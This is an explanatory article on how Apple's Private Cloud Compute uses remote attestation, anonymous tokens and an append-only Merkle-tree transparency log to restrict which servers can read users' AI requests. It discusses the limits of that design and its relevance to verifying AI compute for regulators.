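# Apple Private Cloud Compute's Transparency Log as a Model for Attesting AI Systems

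## What it means for a computer to prove what it is running

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device sends these requests to Apple's servers after checking that each server's software appears in a public record. PCC launched with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features (Apple, 2024).

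The problem that PCC addresses affects almost every cloud service. A user's phone encrypts a request before sending it, but the server has to decrypt it before a large AI model can work on it. The company may promise to delete the request after answering it, and may well do so, but nobody outside can see which software handles the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, describes how such a promise can fail without any bad intent. A new version of the service may inadvertently record sensitive text in its routine logs, or an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may copy user data too. Publishing the source code would not have solved this, because phones and browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm that a service runs an unmodified copy of it.

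A regulator that oversees AI developers has a similar difficulty. Suppose the law requires a developer to report every training run above a certain size, or to test a model before releasing it. The developer does its computing on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models), in data centres that it owns or rents, and the regulator needs a way to know which software runs on those chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them. The question is more pressing between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, argue that much of the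 work of verification is the same whatever the rule, because someone has to identify the models, data and code that a developer used before anyone can test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers letting inspectors read the code, but they would still need to know that the chips run the code they have read. They might also need to know that nothing else ran, a problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses.

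A remote attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, of what software a machine has loaded, which others can check from a distance. PCC relies on remote attestation, and Ansari considers it for AI oversight, as do Baker and colleagues.

### Hashes, signatures and the boot chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as an exact name for a file. Anyone who has the hash of a ten-gigabyte program can check that a copy is identical by hashing the copy and comparing the results. The hash of software or firmware (the low-level code built into a device) that a machine has loaded is called a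 measurement.

A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The person checking also has to know whose public key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular holder, such as a specific processor.

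Computers start up in stages. Code in read-only memory starts a small program called the bootloader, the bootloader starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. Under secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and refuses to start code that the responsible party has not approved. This keeps unapproved code off the machine, but it tells an outsider nothing, so an outsider also needs measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how each stage measures the next before starting it and records the result where the later stage cannot change it. A PCC server runs only code that Apple has signed, and its hardware measures that code.

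Many machines keep the record in a single protected register, which software can extend but not overwrite. If *r* is the register's present value and *m* is the measurement of the next stage, the new value is H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the two joined together. Starting from zero, a bootloader, a kernel and an application with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ leave the value

H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃).

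Anyone who knows the three expected measurements can recompute this value and check that it matches. A tampered kernel cannot conceal its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel started running. To restore the value that an untampered kernel would have produced, the tampered kernel would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen result, and no one knows how to do that.

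The chain starts with code in read-only memory, which no earlier stage measures, and nothing inside the machine can confirm that the machine's signing key is authentic. The hardware component and its key are the root of trust, the term Birkholz and colleagues use for components that somebody has to vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them. In practice the manufacturer does this by arranging for the chip to hold a key and signing a certificate for it. An attacker who gets that key, through a leak at the factory or by extracting it from the chip, can sign false statements that the machine is running software it has never loaded.

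The trusted computing base is broader than the root of trust and consists of all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that a server does not retain requests, it includes the processor, its firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the AI model. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, a 2023 article by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and other Microsoft researchers, describes a tradeoff. Developers can protect one small program, which keeps the base small but often takes considerable effort because code must be rewritten. Or they can protect an entire virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others), which runs existing software with little or no change but has a large base that keeps changing.

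Confidential computing is a way to remove the machine's operator from that base. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines it as the protection of data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment is isolated so that the machine's other software and its administrators cannot read or alter the data or change the code. The paper places long, invasive physical attacks on the chip and tampering during manufacture outside the scope of this protection. The aim is to make access not worth the operator's effort, though the Consortium acknowledges that nation states may judge the effort differently.

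### One attestation, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. One device can fill both roles, as an iPhone does with PCC, so "relying party" can refer to whoever checks an attestation and acts on it, whether a phone or a regulator. The relying party also needs reference values to compare the attestation with. These are published measurements of known software, and they usually come from the manufacturer of the software or hardware.

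Products differ in the details, but a generic attestation runs as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The relying party sends the machine a nonce, which is an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. **Signed measurements.** The machine's root of trust gathers the measurements, adds the nonce and usually a public key belonging to the machine, and signs all of it together.
3. **Certificate check.** The relying party checks the signature. It then follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's own key, which it already holds, and makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
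4. **Comparison with reference values.** The relying party confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with the reference values. It may demand an exact match, or accept any value from an approved set, or require a firmware version no older than a certain number.
5. **Decision.** The relying party applies its own policy. A phone sends the user's request or withholds it; a bank, in one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, might refuse to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

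The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record a valid attestation, change the software, and keep presenting the recording. The public key protects against an impostor that passes the challenge to a genuine server, returns that server's valid answer, and then collects the user's data itself. If the phone encrypts its request to the key in the signed statement, the impostor receives only text it cannot decrypt.

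Neither method makes the evidence fully current. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows the signing took place after the challenge, but the machine may have taken the measurements long before, typically when it started up. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over a program on a server that has been running for a month, the measurements still match, because they describe what the server loaded and the attacker has loaded nothing that the hardware records. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect compromises of this general sort, in which the attested code is buggy or leaks its key, to be more common than failures of the hardware.

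### Genuine machine, identified software, good behaviour

A successful attestation does not by itself show that a service is safe, because that conclusion combines three claims that rest on different evidence.

One claim is that the machine is genuine, meaning the signature comes from a real chip of the stated make with its protections intact. The evidence is the manufacturer's certificate, so the claim is only as strong as the manufacturer's handling of keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that a corrupt hardware platform can issue attestations with arbitrary contents, and they suggest accepting only processors known to be in particular data centres and rejecting firmware with known defects. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

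Another claim is that the machine runs software X. The evidence is the signed measurement, which is reliable only if the machine is genuine. It also covers only what the machine measured. If a server measures its operating system but not a configuration file that it reads later, the attestation does not cover the file. The measurement identifies X only by a hash, so it is useful to the relying party only if someone has published a software image, the complete package that the server boots and runs, with the same hash.

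Attestation gives no support to the third claim, that software X behaves well. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for medical questions on servers with sound attestation hardware. Its engineers have written release 12 to save every request to a file so that they can investigate faults. Management approves the release, and the company publishes its measurement as a reference value. When a patient's phone sends a challenge, the signature is valid, the certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer, the nonce is correct, and the measurement matches release 12. The phone then sends the patient's question, and the server saves it to the file.

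The attestation was correct, because the machine was genuine and ran release 12. Only someone who had examined release 12 could have told the patient that it keeps requests. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a more hostile version, in which a provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, directs one user to a variant of the service that silently forwards everything to a third party. The provider signs the variant and presents it as a security update, and the hardware attests to it correctly. The user would find this hard to notice because the service's replies stay the same.

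Birkholz and colleagues make a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, and trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation informs that choice. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that a developer produced a model as declared from checking that the model has the properties a rule requires. A regulator with perfect attestations from every GPU would therefore still have to evaluate the software those attestations identify.

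In principle, a user who trusts no one could download the source code and all its dependencies, review everything, compile it, and compare the resulting hash with the attested one. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider this impossible in practice because reviewers still find critical vulnerabilities in code many years after its deployment, and users cannot wait for a full review every time a cloud provider updates its service, which often happens weekly and is sometimes urgent because of a security flaw. They propose instead that providers enter all the code they deploy in a public ledger that providers cannot quietly edit, and that users' devices refuse any server whose code is missing from it. A small number of specialist auditors could then examine any version, even after deployment, and trace a bad one to whoever signed it. Apple built PCC around a record of this kind and relies on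 the user's device to enforce it.

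## How an iPhone decides which servers may read a request

Apple built PCC to meet five requirements, and each rules out something that ordinary cloud services permit. Apple defines them in the post that introduced the system:

- Stateless computation forbids PCC to use a request for anything except answering it, to make it available to anyone but the user, or to keep any part of it once the answer has gone back. The ban covers logs and debugging.
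- Enforceable guarantees forbid PCC to depend for its privacy on parts that nobody can constrain by technical means. A load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic across servers, is one such part if it decrypts the traffic passing through it.
- No privileged runtime access forbids any interface through which Apple's engineers could get round the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. It also forbids any way to widen their access while a server is running.
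- Non-targetability forbids a design in which an attacker who controls a few servers can steer a chosen person's requests to them.
- Verifiable transparency forbids Apple to run production software that differs from the software researchers can inspect.

All five still applied when Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. New features have stretched the first one, though. Apple expanded its technical manual for the system, the PCC Security Guide, on 7 July 2026. The guide now covers an agent that holds a conversation over one persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state", according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents. Some data can therefore outlast a single answer, within limits.

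### Proving eligibility without giving a name

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the device's side of PCC works, based on analysis of the compiled programs on an iPhone and a Mac. A background program chooses between the model on the device and PCC. The user does not see which it chose, and Apple offers no setting to stay with the local model. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summarising a text or suggesting a reply to an email went to PCC.

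Apple wants to serve only genuine Apple devices and ration a free service without being able to tell who sent which request. It does this with anonymous credentials, which a device obtains in two stages. The device first shows Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible and receives a Token Granting Token specific to that user and device. It then presents this token to a separate Token Granting Service and receives a batch of One-Time Tokens, one for each request. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *Too Private to Tell* that a Mac tries to keep 50 One-Time Tokens available. Those tokens expired after about 12 hours, while a Token Granting Token lasted several days.

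The anonymity comes from blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without receiving it in readable form. In simplified form, the service has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private key *d*. The device picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the service *m*·*r*ᵉ mod *n*, which looks random. The service signs what it received:

(*m*·*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ·*r* (mod *n*)

The device divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*. When the service later receives *m* with its signature, it can confirm that it signed the token. It cannot tell which signing request the token came from, because it saw neither *m* nor *r* when signing.

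The token carries no name, but the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, could still help identify them. Devices therefore send requests through a relay run by third parties, including Cloudflare and Fastly, according to Zhou and colleagues. The relay receives the IP address but cannot decrypt the request, and Apple receives the request without the IP address. Dittmar and colleagues note that this separation holds only while Apple and the relay's operator do not share address data. Only the Identity Service deals with the device directly, since it must verify that the device is real.

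| Part of the system | Data it receives | Data it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | The device's identity and IP address | Any request |
| Third-party relay | The IP address and an encrypted request | The text of the request |
| Apple's gateway and load balancer | A One-Time Token and the type of model needed | The IP address, the user's identity and the text |
| The node that answers | The text and the Token Granting Token | The IP address, and the user's name unless the text contains it |

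Apple's servers enforce these token rules more loosely than its documents suggest. The guide describes a check that each One-Time Token derives from the accompanying Token Granting Token, but Dittmar and colleagues swapped in tokens from another Mac and PCC still answered. They could use a One-Time Token between two and five times before it stopped working. The servers also accepted a Token Granting Token whose signature they had overwritten with zeros. Zhou and colleagues found the likely reason in Apple's published source code, where a configurable setting lets requests proceed by default even when a check fails. When Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol. These gaps mostly weaken Apple's ability to ration the service. They do not let an unapproved server read a request, because the device runs a separate check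 to prevent that.

### What the device checks before it encrypts

The device asks the load balancer for servers and receives a subset of nodes that are likely to be free. Each node has an attestation bundle, a package of signed evidence about its hardware and software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* accompanied the release of source code for CloudAttestation, which builds the bundles on the node and validates them, and Thimble, which contains `privatecloudcomputed`, the program on the user's device that applies this validation. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so nobody outside the company can compile the published source and check that it produces the program Apple ships. However, Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that on the iPhones and Macs they examined, a program of the same name validates the node's attestation and sends out the request.

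The device first checks whether a server is genuine. Each server contains a Secure Enclave, an isolated processor inside Apple's chips that protects cryptographic keys. After inspecting a server's hardware, Apple issues a certificate for keys derived from an identifier unique to that server's Secure Enclave. The device sends nothing to a server whose certificate it cannot validate.

The measurements come next. According to Apple, a node can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the node is running. The node also cannot generate new executable code as it runs. AI software often generates code this way for speed, but doing so would leave a gap in the measurements. Because Apple approves code separately for each node, the signed boot documents of two identical servers differ. An appendix to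 the guide explains how to reduce such a document to a standard form, called a release, which a device can compare with the log.

The bundle also ties the node's public encryption key to this evidence to guard against impersonation. The Secure Enclave holds the matching private key, which Apple says nobody can duplicate or extract.

The device then looks for the node's release in the transparency log, a public record that Apple can add entries to but cannot remove them from undetected. An inclusion proof, a short list of hashes, shows that an entry is in the log, so the device does not have to download the whole log. The log entry serves as the reference value, and the device has no fallback if the release is missing.

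Only after these checks does the device lock the request. It encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the model's settings under a single key *K*. It then encrypts *K* separately to the public key of each node it has accepted, a step called wrapping. If the load balancer offered nodes 1 to 4 and node 3 failed a check, the device would send:

Enc(*K*, request), Wrap(*pk*₁, *K*), Wrap(*pk*₂, *K*), Wrap(*pk*₄, *K*)

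Here *pk*₁ is the public key of node 1, and so on. Node 3 could not read the message even if it received all of it, and neither could the relay, the gateway or the load balancer. This is how Apple keeps those three outside the trusted computing base for request confidentiality.

The gateway checks the One-Time Token and passes the message to a node, which unwraps *K*, decrypts the request and runs the model. After the node returns the answer, the program that ran the model deletes the request. The node also periodically recycles the memory that handled user data, in case any remained there by mistake. At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for the node's data storage and does not save the old ones, so data written before the restart becomes unreadable. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the software has to handle deletion, since no cryptographic protocol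 can force a server to delete what it has decrypted. Users therefore rely on the node's software matching the log and on what reviewers have found in the logged software.

Two features of the current system complicate that match, the first of which is configuration. The guide describes "runtime-configurable properties" that manage a node's behaviour between restarts, and ConductAtlas lists an appendix on the programs that read them. One option, for example, decides whether a failed token check stops a request, so the same measured program behaves differently with it on and off. A reviewer of a logged release therefore has to consider every value its settings can take.

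A single request may now involve several nodes. An agent on one server, the proxy node, can call tools on other nodes, and the user's device does not check each of them. According to the guide, the proxy node validates their attestations on the device's behalf, which Apple calls transitive trust. If the device has confirmed that the proxy runs a logged release, and that release refuses unlogged nodes, the data reaches only logged nodes. But a bug in the proxy's check could let data through to an unlogged node even though the device's own check passed.

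### A build outside the log and a harmful build inside it

An iPhone sends no readable requests to an unlogged server, so anyone who wants PCC software to handle user data has to record it in the public log first. If Apple had only published the log and left researchers to notice discrepancies, disclosure would have been voluntary, and Apple could have run other software on a few servers without losing any traffic.

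Apple engineers debugging a fault that appears only under real traffic might build a version of the node software that copies each request to a diagnostic file, then install it on one server without adding it to the transparency log. Secure boot would allow the software to run because Apple had signed it. The Secure Enclave would measure it as usual, and the server's attestation bundle would accurately report a release that matches no log entry. An iPhone that the load balancer sent to this server would find no match and would not wrap the request's key for it, so the server could not decrypt the request.

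Code signing protects PCC from outsiders, who cannot sign software as Apple, while the log guards against Apple itself and any employee or thief with Apple's signing key. To receive data, they would have to log their build, make the hardware report a false measurement, or change the check on the phone.

A harmful build that someone has logged is much harder to stop. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a working model of this case for Apple Reference Image, a feature from September 2026 that certifies a photograph as a genuine camera capture and sends the raw image to PCC for processing. They wrote two server programs that resize a photograph and return it as a JPEG. The second program also trained a small neural network for one step on a 64 × 64 pixel version of the photograph and stored part of the resulting gradient, the numbers that show how the network's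 internal values should change.

The gradient looks like technical data about the network, but it contained the picture. For the kind of layer they used, with a single image *x* as input, the gradient for one neuron's weights is the gradient for its bias (a single number) multiplied by *x*:

∇*W* = ∇*b* · *x*, and so *x* = ∇*W* / ∇*b*

Dividing one stored quantity by the other recovers the image if ∇*b* is not zero. Across 27 photographs, the reconstruction differed from the network's input by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel, which is rounding error. The file was about 48 kilobytes. Both programs passed the same attestation and log checks, and their JPEGs were identical byte for byte. The second program was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower in the median. When Husain and Nguyen removed its measurement from the log, the client in their model refused it, as with the diagnostic build above.

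The experiment ran in ordinary software containers, with a software key in place of a Secure Enclave and a log that never grew. Husain and Nguyen state that it is no evidence that Apple trains on photographs. It tests only the acceptance rule, which requires a valid attestation and a log entry. Real PCC nodes would also make it harder to keep or export data. Data in a node's storage becomes unreadable at the next restart, and only logs and metrics in formats Apple has specified beforehand can leave the node. A harmful release would have to alter one of these mechanisms or secretly pass data through it, and the evidence would be in the software image Apple has promised to publish.

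Apple commits to releasing each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A harmful release could therefore serve requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it, for instance in the Virtual Research Environment, Apple's tool for running PCC software on a Mac. The log entry and image would then be evidence against whoever made the entry, since Apple cannot withdraw it unnoticed and the image shows what the servers were running. For a patient or a lawyer whose text had already leaked, this evidence could at best help them obtain redress.

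### What one compromised node can reach

The iPhone's checks assume that the Secure Enclave's reports are accurate. Apple's threat model includes an attacker who has physical access to a node and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protections. A compromised node might present a valid attestation bundle while leaking every request it decrypts, and the iPhone would accept it. Apple addresses this risk with target diffusion, which is meant to prevent an attacker who controls one node from choosing whose data it receives.

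Under target diffusion, the load balancer picks nodes without information that identifies the user. The relay has removed the IP address, the One-Time Token carries no identity, and the metadata the load balancer can read includes little beyond which model the request needs. Each device also wraps its key to only a small group of nodes, which limits how many requests any single node can decrypt. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer traffic by IP address.

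Suppose a fleet has 10,000 nodes, each device wraps its key to 40 of them, and the load balancer chooses evenly. One compromised node could decrypt 0.4 per cent of all requests but would normally process only one in 10,000. An attacker would therefore have a 0.01 per cent chance of getting a particular person's next request. But someone who sends 20 requests a day makes 7,300 in a year, and the chance that at least one of them passes through the bad node is 1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 52 per cent. Target diffusion defeats attacks aimed at one person, but it cannot stop an undetected bad node from collecting a random sample of everyone's data. To guard against that, Apple depends on making hardware attacks expensive and likely to be discovered.

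An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could try to favour the bad node. Apple says that outsiders can audit the load balancer's choices statistically, since a node that appears too often in the subsets would stand out. In *PCC*, published in June 2024 before Apple had released any code, the security firm Trail of Bits argues that an adversary with that much control should be able to fake the distribution unless the audit takes place at the network level. The firm also thinks a flaw might leak identifying information to the load balancer, but that the cost of exploiting it would deter anyone short of a nation state.

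Anonymity also has limits inside the node. A request to summarise an email contains the names in the email, and no relay can remove them. Dittmar and colleagues found that requests can also be linked through Apple's tokens. Each One-Time Token contains a hash of the Token Granting Token joined to a random salt, and anyone who has all three can tell that two requests came from the same device. Only the node that processes a request receives them together, so the weakness matters mainly if that node is compromised. It could then group a user's requests over the life of a Token Granting Token, and a signature in one email might identify the user behind all of them.

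### Whose keys are they?

Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection, that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys." Apple designs the chip, certifies each node's keys, signs the software, operates the log and writes the program on the phone that checks all of these. In a cloud service built on another company's processors, a dishonest operator would usually need the chip maker's help to forge an attestation, but Apple is both the operator and the chip maker.

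The forgery would be simple in principle. Apple could create a signing key on an ordinary computer, issue it a node certificate, and use it to sign a bundle containing the measurement of a legitimate logged release and an encryption key that the computer controls. The phone would find a valid certificate and a matching log entry, and would wrap the request key for a machine that could be running anything. The log would offer no protection, because its entries would be accurate and the bundle would misrepresent only the machine. No mathematical check on the phone could expose this, because the phone's checks start by trusting the manufacturer's certificate.

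Apple's best reply is that forging a node would require a false certificate. The private keys of genuine nodes stay inside their Secure Enclaves, so an Apple administrator cannot look one up and sign with it. A forger would have to get the false certificate through a process in which, according to Apple, several teams cross-check data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them. Apple (2026) published an audit report on this provisioning system that covers the year to April 2026. Even with a false certificate, one forged node would receive only a small, random share of requests. To read a chosen person's messages, Apple would need a great many forged nodes or the help of the relay's operator, and in either case more people would know.

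Apple writes the operating system that displays an iPhone user's messages before any of them reach PCC. If Apple were willing to forge attestations, it could take the text directly from the phone, so using PCC requires little trust beyond what buying the phone required. For iPhone owners, this seems to me the stronger half of the reply, although it works only for relying parties who already trust Apple's devices.

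Neither part of the reply removes the single point of trust. For Google's servers, whose hardware Apple does not make, Apple now requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, and it keeps an append-only record of the machines in the fleet. A forger would need to defeat or recruit more than one company. Apple still approves all the software, however, and Husain and Nguyen observe that extra hardware vendors do not protect against a harmful release that Apple has approved and logged.

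## What a public append-only log proves

The second program in Husain and Nguyen's model passed every check because its measurement was in the log. A real operator who logged such a program would leave evidence of it, provided nobody could later withdraw the entry or show it to only some readers. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, prevents an operator from withdrawing an entry unnoticed, but preventing the operator from keeping two versions of the log takes outside help.

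### Eight releases in a tree

Suppose a log holds eight software releases. The operator hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. If *h*₁₋₂ is the hash covering releases 1 and 2, and so on, the calculation is:

- *h*₁₋₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise for *h*₃₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈
- *h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₋₂ ‖ *h*₃₋₄) and *h*₅₋₈ = H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)
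- *R*₈ = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈)

The final hash, *R*₈, is the root. Changing one character of any release changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This short signed record, called the tree head, represents the whole log.

Working logs also add a prefix to the data before hashing it, which these formulas leave out. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a design guide for the company's open-source log software, uses a zero byte for entries and a different prefix for pairs of hashes. Without the prefixes, someone could pass off a joined pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry that nobody logged.

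Now suppose a server attests that it runs release 6. The phone has the signed root and wants to know whether release 6 is in the log. It needs only three hashes, *h*₅, *h*₇₋₈ and *h*₁₋₄, which together form the inclusion proof. The phone computes *h*₆ itself from the release that the server attested to, and then works upwards:

- H(*h*₅ ‖ *h*₆) gives *h*₅₋₆
- H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈) gives *h*₅₋₈
- H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈) gives the root

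If the hash the phone computes equals the signed root, release 6 is in the log. If the server runs different software, the phone starts from a different hash, and the operator would have to break SHA-256 to find three hashes that still lead to the same root.

An earlier version of Android's start-up checks, documented by the Android Open Source Project, applied this method to the phone's own software. The device compared a hash of its stored software data with the one in the proof, recalculated the root, compared it with the log's root, and checked the signature with a public key. That key has to be on the device already. If the phone accepted any key supplied with the proof, an attacker could give it a valid proof from a fake log.

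A tree with *n* entries has about log₂ *n* levels, and the proof needs one hash per level. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds 32 more.

### Checking that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof refers to a single root, so it cannot show whether the operator has rewritten the log since yesterday. Checking that requires a saved copy of yesterday's root and a consistency proof between it and the current root.

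Suppose a researcher recorded the root when the log had six releases. That root was

*R*₆ = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆)

The log now has eight releases, and the operator supplies *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈. The researcher recalculates *R*₆ from the first two hashes and compares it with the root in her notes. She then calculates H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)) from all three and compares it with the new signed root. If both match, the new log begins with the same six releases in the same order.

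If the operator had altered release 3, the hash covering releases 1 to 4 would have changed. The new hash would not reproduce *R*₆ and the old one would not reproduce the new root, so no single hash could pass both checks. The proof is never much longer than an inclusion proof. It needs at most about log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million entries, and sometimes far fewer. Proving that a log grew from four releases to eight takes only one hash, *h*₅₋₈, because the old root is already part of the new tree.

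The operator can still destroy the content of an entry. Google points out that a log could replace a removed entry with its hash, which leaves the root unchanged. But anyone who downloaded the log would see that the content was missing, and anyone with a copy of the entry could show that it matches the hash.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023), which models such protocols mathematically, describes the log as untrusted because anyone can verify the data it outputs. The proofs work even if the operator is dishonest, but the reader has to keep an old root or trust someone else's copy.

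### What Apple puts in its log

Apple commits to publishing the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, so a log entry identifies a release by its hash, and the software itself is stored elsewhere. Google recommends this arrangement for any log whose entries would otherwise be very large. With this arrangement, an entry commits Apple to an exact set of files without making them available. If Apple missed its deadline for publishing an image, every proof would still verify, but the entry would remain publicly visible in the log with no matching image.

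Google's guide calls a log read-transparent if anyone can read it and request proofs, and write-transparent if anyone can also submit entries. Google considers public submission vital because it reassures readers that nobody filtered the entries before they reached the log. But it also lets strangers write permanent data, so the operator needs admission rules, usually a required format and a signature from an approved key. Website certificate logs work this way.

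Apple's log records Apple's own releases, and outsiders can read it. The operator's ability to leave entries out matters less here than it does for websites, because iPhones refuse unlogged releases and Apple gains nothing by omitting one. Public submission would still help in one case. If a researcher obtained an unlogged build that Apple had signed, they could log it without Apple's cooperation.

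An appendix to the PCC Security Guide, which ConductAtlas lists as "The protocol for communication with the transparency log service", gives the rules for exchanging proofs. Another appendix covers the Apple Intelligence Report, the transparency data that users can see on their own devices. Apple compares the log with the log-backed map, a lookup table with a logged history, that protects iMessage.

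An append-only log keeps entries for software that is no longer safe to run. Suppose release 3 has a flaw that exposes requests, and Apple fixes it in release 4. Release 3 must stay in the log and its inclusion proof remains valid, so an attacker who could start a server on release 3 would pass a check that looked only for inclusion. Since the entry can't be deleted, the log's designers need another way to reject old releases, such as an expiry date in each entry or a minimum version that the phone enforces. Apple's approval of code for each individual node also helps, because the attacker would need a node still allowed to run release 3.

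### Somebody has to read the entries

Google's guide says that a log normally acts "as an observatory, not as a police officer". It advises operators to accept some technically invalid entries, as long as the signature is good, so that others can trace them to the signer. A log that rejected every bad entry would be a poorer record of misconduct.

A phone refuses to use any server whose software release is missing from the log, but it checks only that the entry exists. A harmful release can therefore start copying requests on the day Apple logs it, perhaps weeks before outsiders have the software image.

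Website certificates are an easier case. A browser trusts a site because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, has signed its certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a system that logs certificates publicly so that anyone can notice suspect ones. The owner of example.com knows which certificates she ordered, so if another one appears in the log, she can tell immediately that something is wrong. She also has a strong reason to check, because an impostor would be deceiving her customers.

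No entry in Apple's log belongs to a reader in this way. An iPhone owner who looks at release 8 sees a hash and has no basis for judging whether it should be there. Someone has to take the software apart to learn whether it is harmful, and the harm falls on millions of people who each have little reason to pay for that work. Apple tries to encourage it with a bug bounty. According to Apple, the research tools it released in October 2024 let outsiders list the releases and verify the log's consistency. A short script can check consistency, but reading the code requires specialists.

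Published information can also go unnoticed. In a Hacker News discussion of those tools, a commenter called mike_hearn, who said he had worked on similar systems, recalled that WhatsApp had documented a counter that tracks how often users forward an encrypted message. In his experience, hardly anyone, even in the technology industry, understood what this meant for privacy. He argued that an outsider should audit every version and that the client should refuse unaudited ones, but said most companies reject this for fear it would slow them down.

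His proposal would make the log control releases instead of only recording them, which would delay urgent security fixes. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues preferred review after deployment because of that delay. The best case for reviewing afterwards came from kfreds, another commenter in the thread, who works on a transparency log called Sigsum. kfreds argued that the architecture forces a dishonest operator to make explicit claims that others can prove false, and that several people would probably have to conspire to make them.

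### When phones and researchers see different logs

This deterrent works only if the people who could prove the claim false see the same claim that the phone receives. The operator might show them something else, which is called a split view.

Take the log when it has seven releases and everyone agrees on them. The operator prepares a harmful release, with hash *h*₈, and a harmless one, with hash *g*₈, and makes each of them the eighth entry in a separate version of the log:

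- Phones get the root *A* = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ H(*h*₇ ‖ *h*₈)))
- Researchers get the root *B* = H(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ H(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ H(*h*₇ ‖ *g*₈)))

The operator signs both root hashes, *A* and *B*. A phone connecting to a server with the harmful release receives the proof *h*₇, *h*₅₋₆, *h*₁₋₄, calculates *A*, and finds a valid signature on it. A researcher downloads the log, sees the harmless release in eighth place, calculates *B*, and finds a valid signature on that too. She also asks for a consistency proof from the seven-entry log she recorded last month, and it verifies because *B* extends that log. *A* extends it too, so every check that the phone or the researcher can make alone succeeds.

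Anyone who compares *A* and *B* can detect the attack, because they will see two different signed roots for a log of eight entries, and an honest operator never signs two. The operator can't merge the two versions later, since no consistency proof leads from *A* to a log that contains *g*₈. It has to add the ninth release to both versions and keep the phones and the researchers from comparing roots for as long as the log runs. The IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, calls this a "forked view" and says that users can easily detect it by communicating outside the system.

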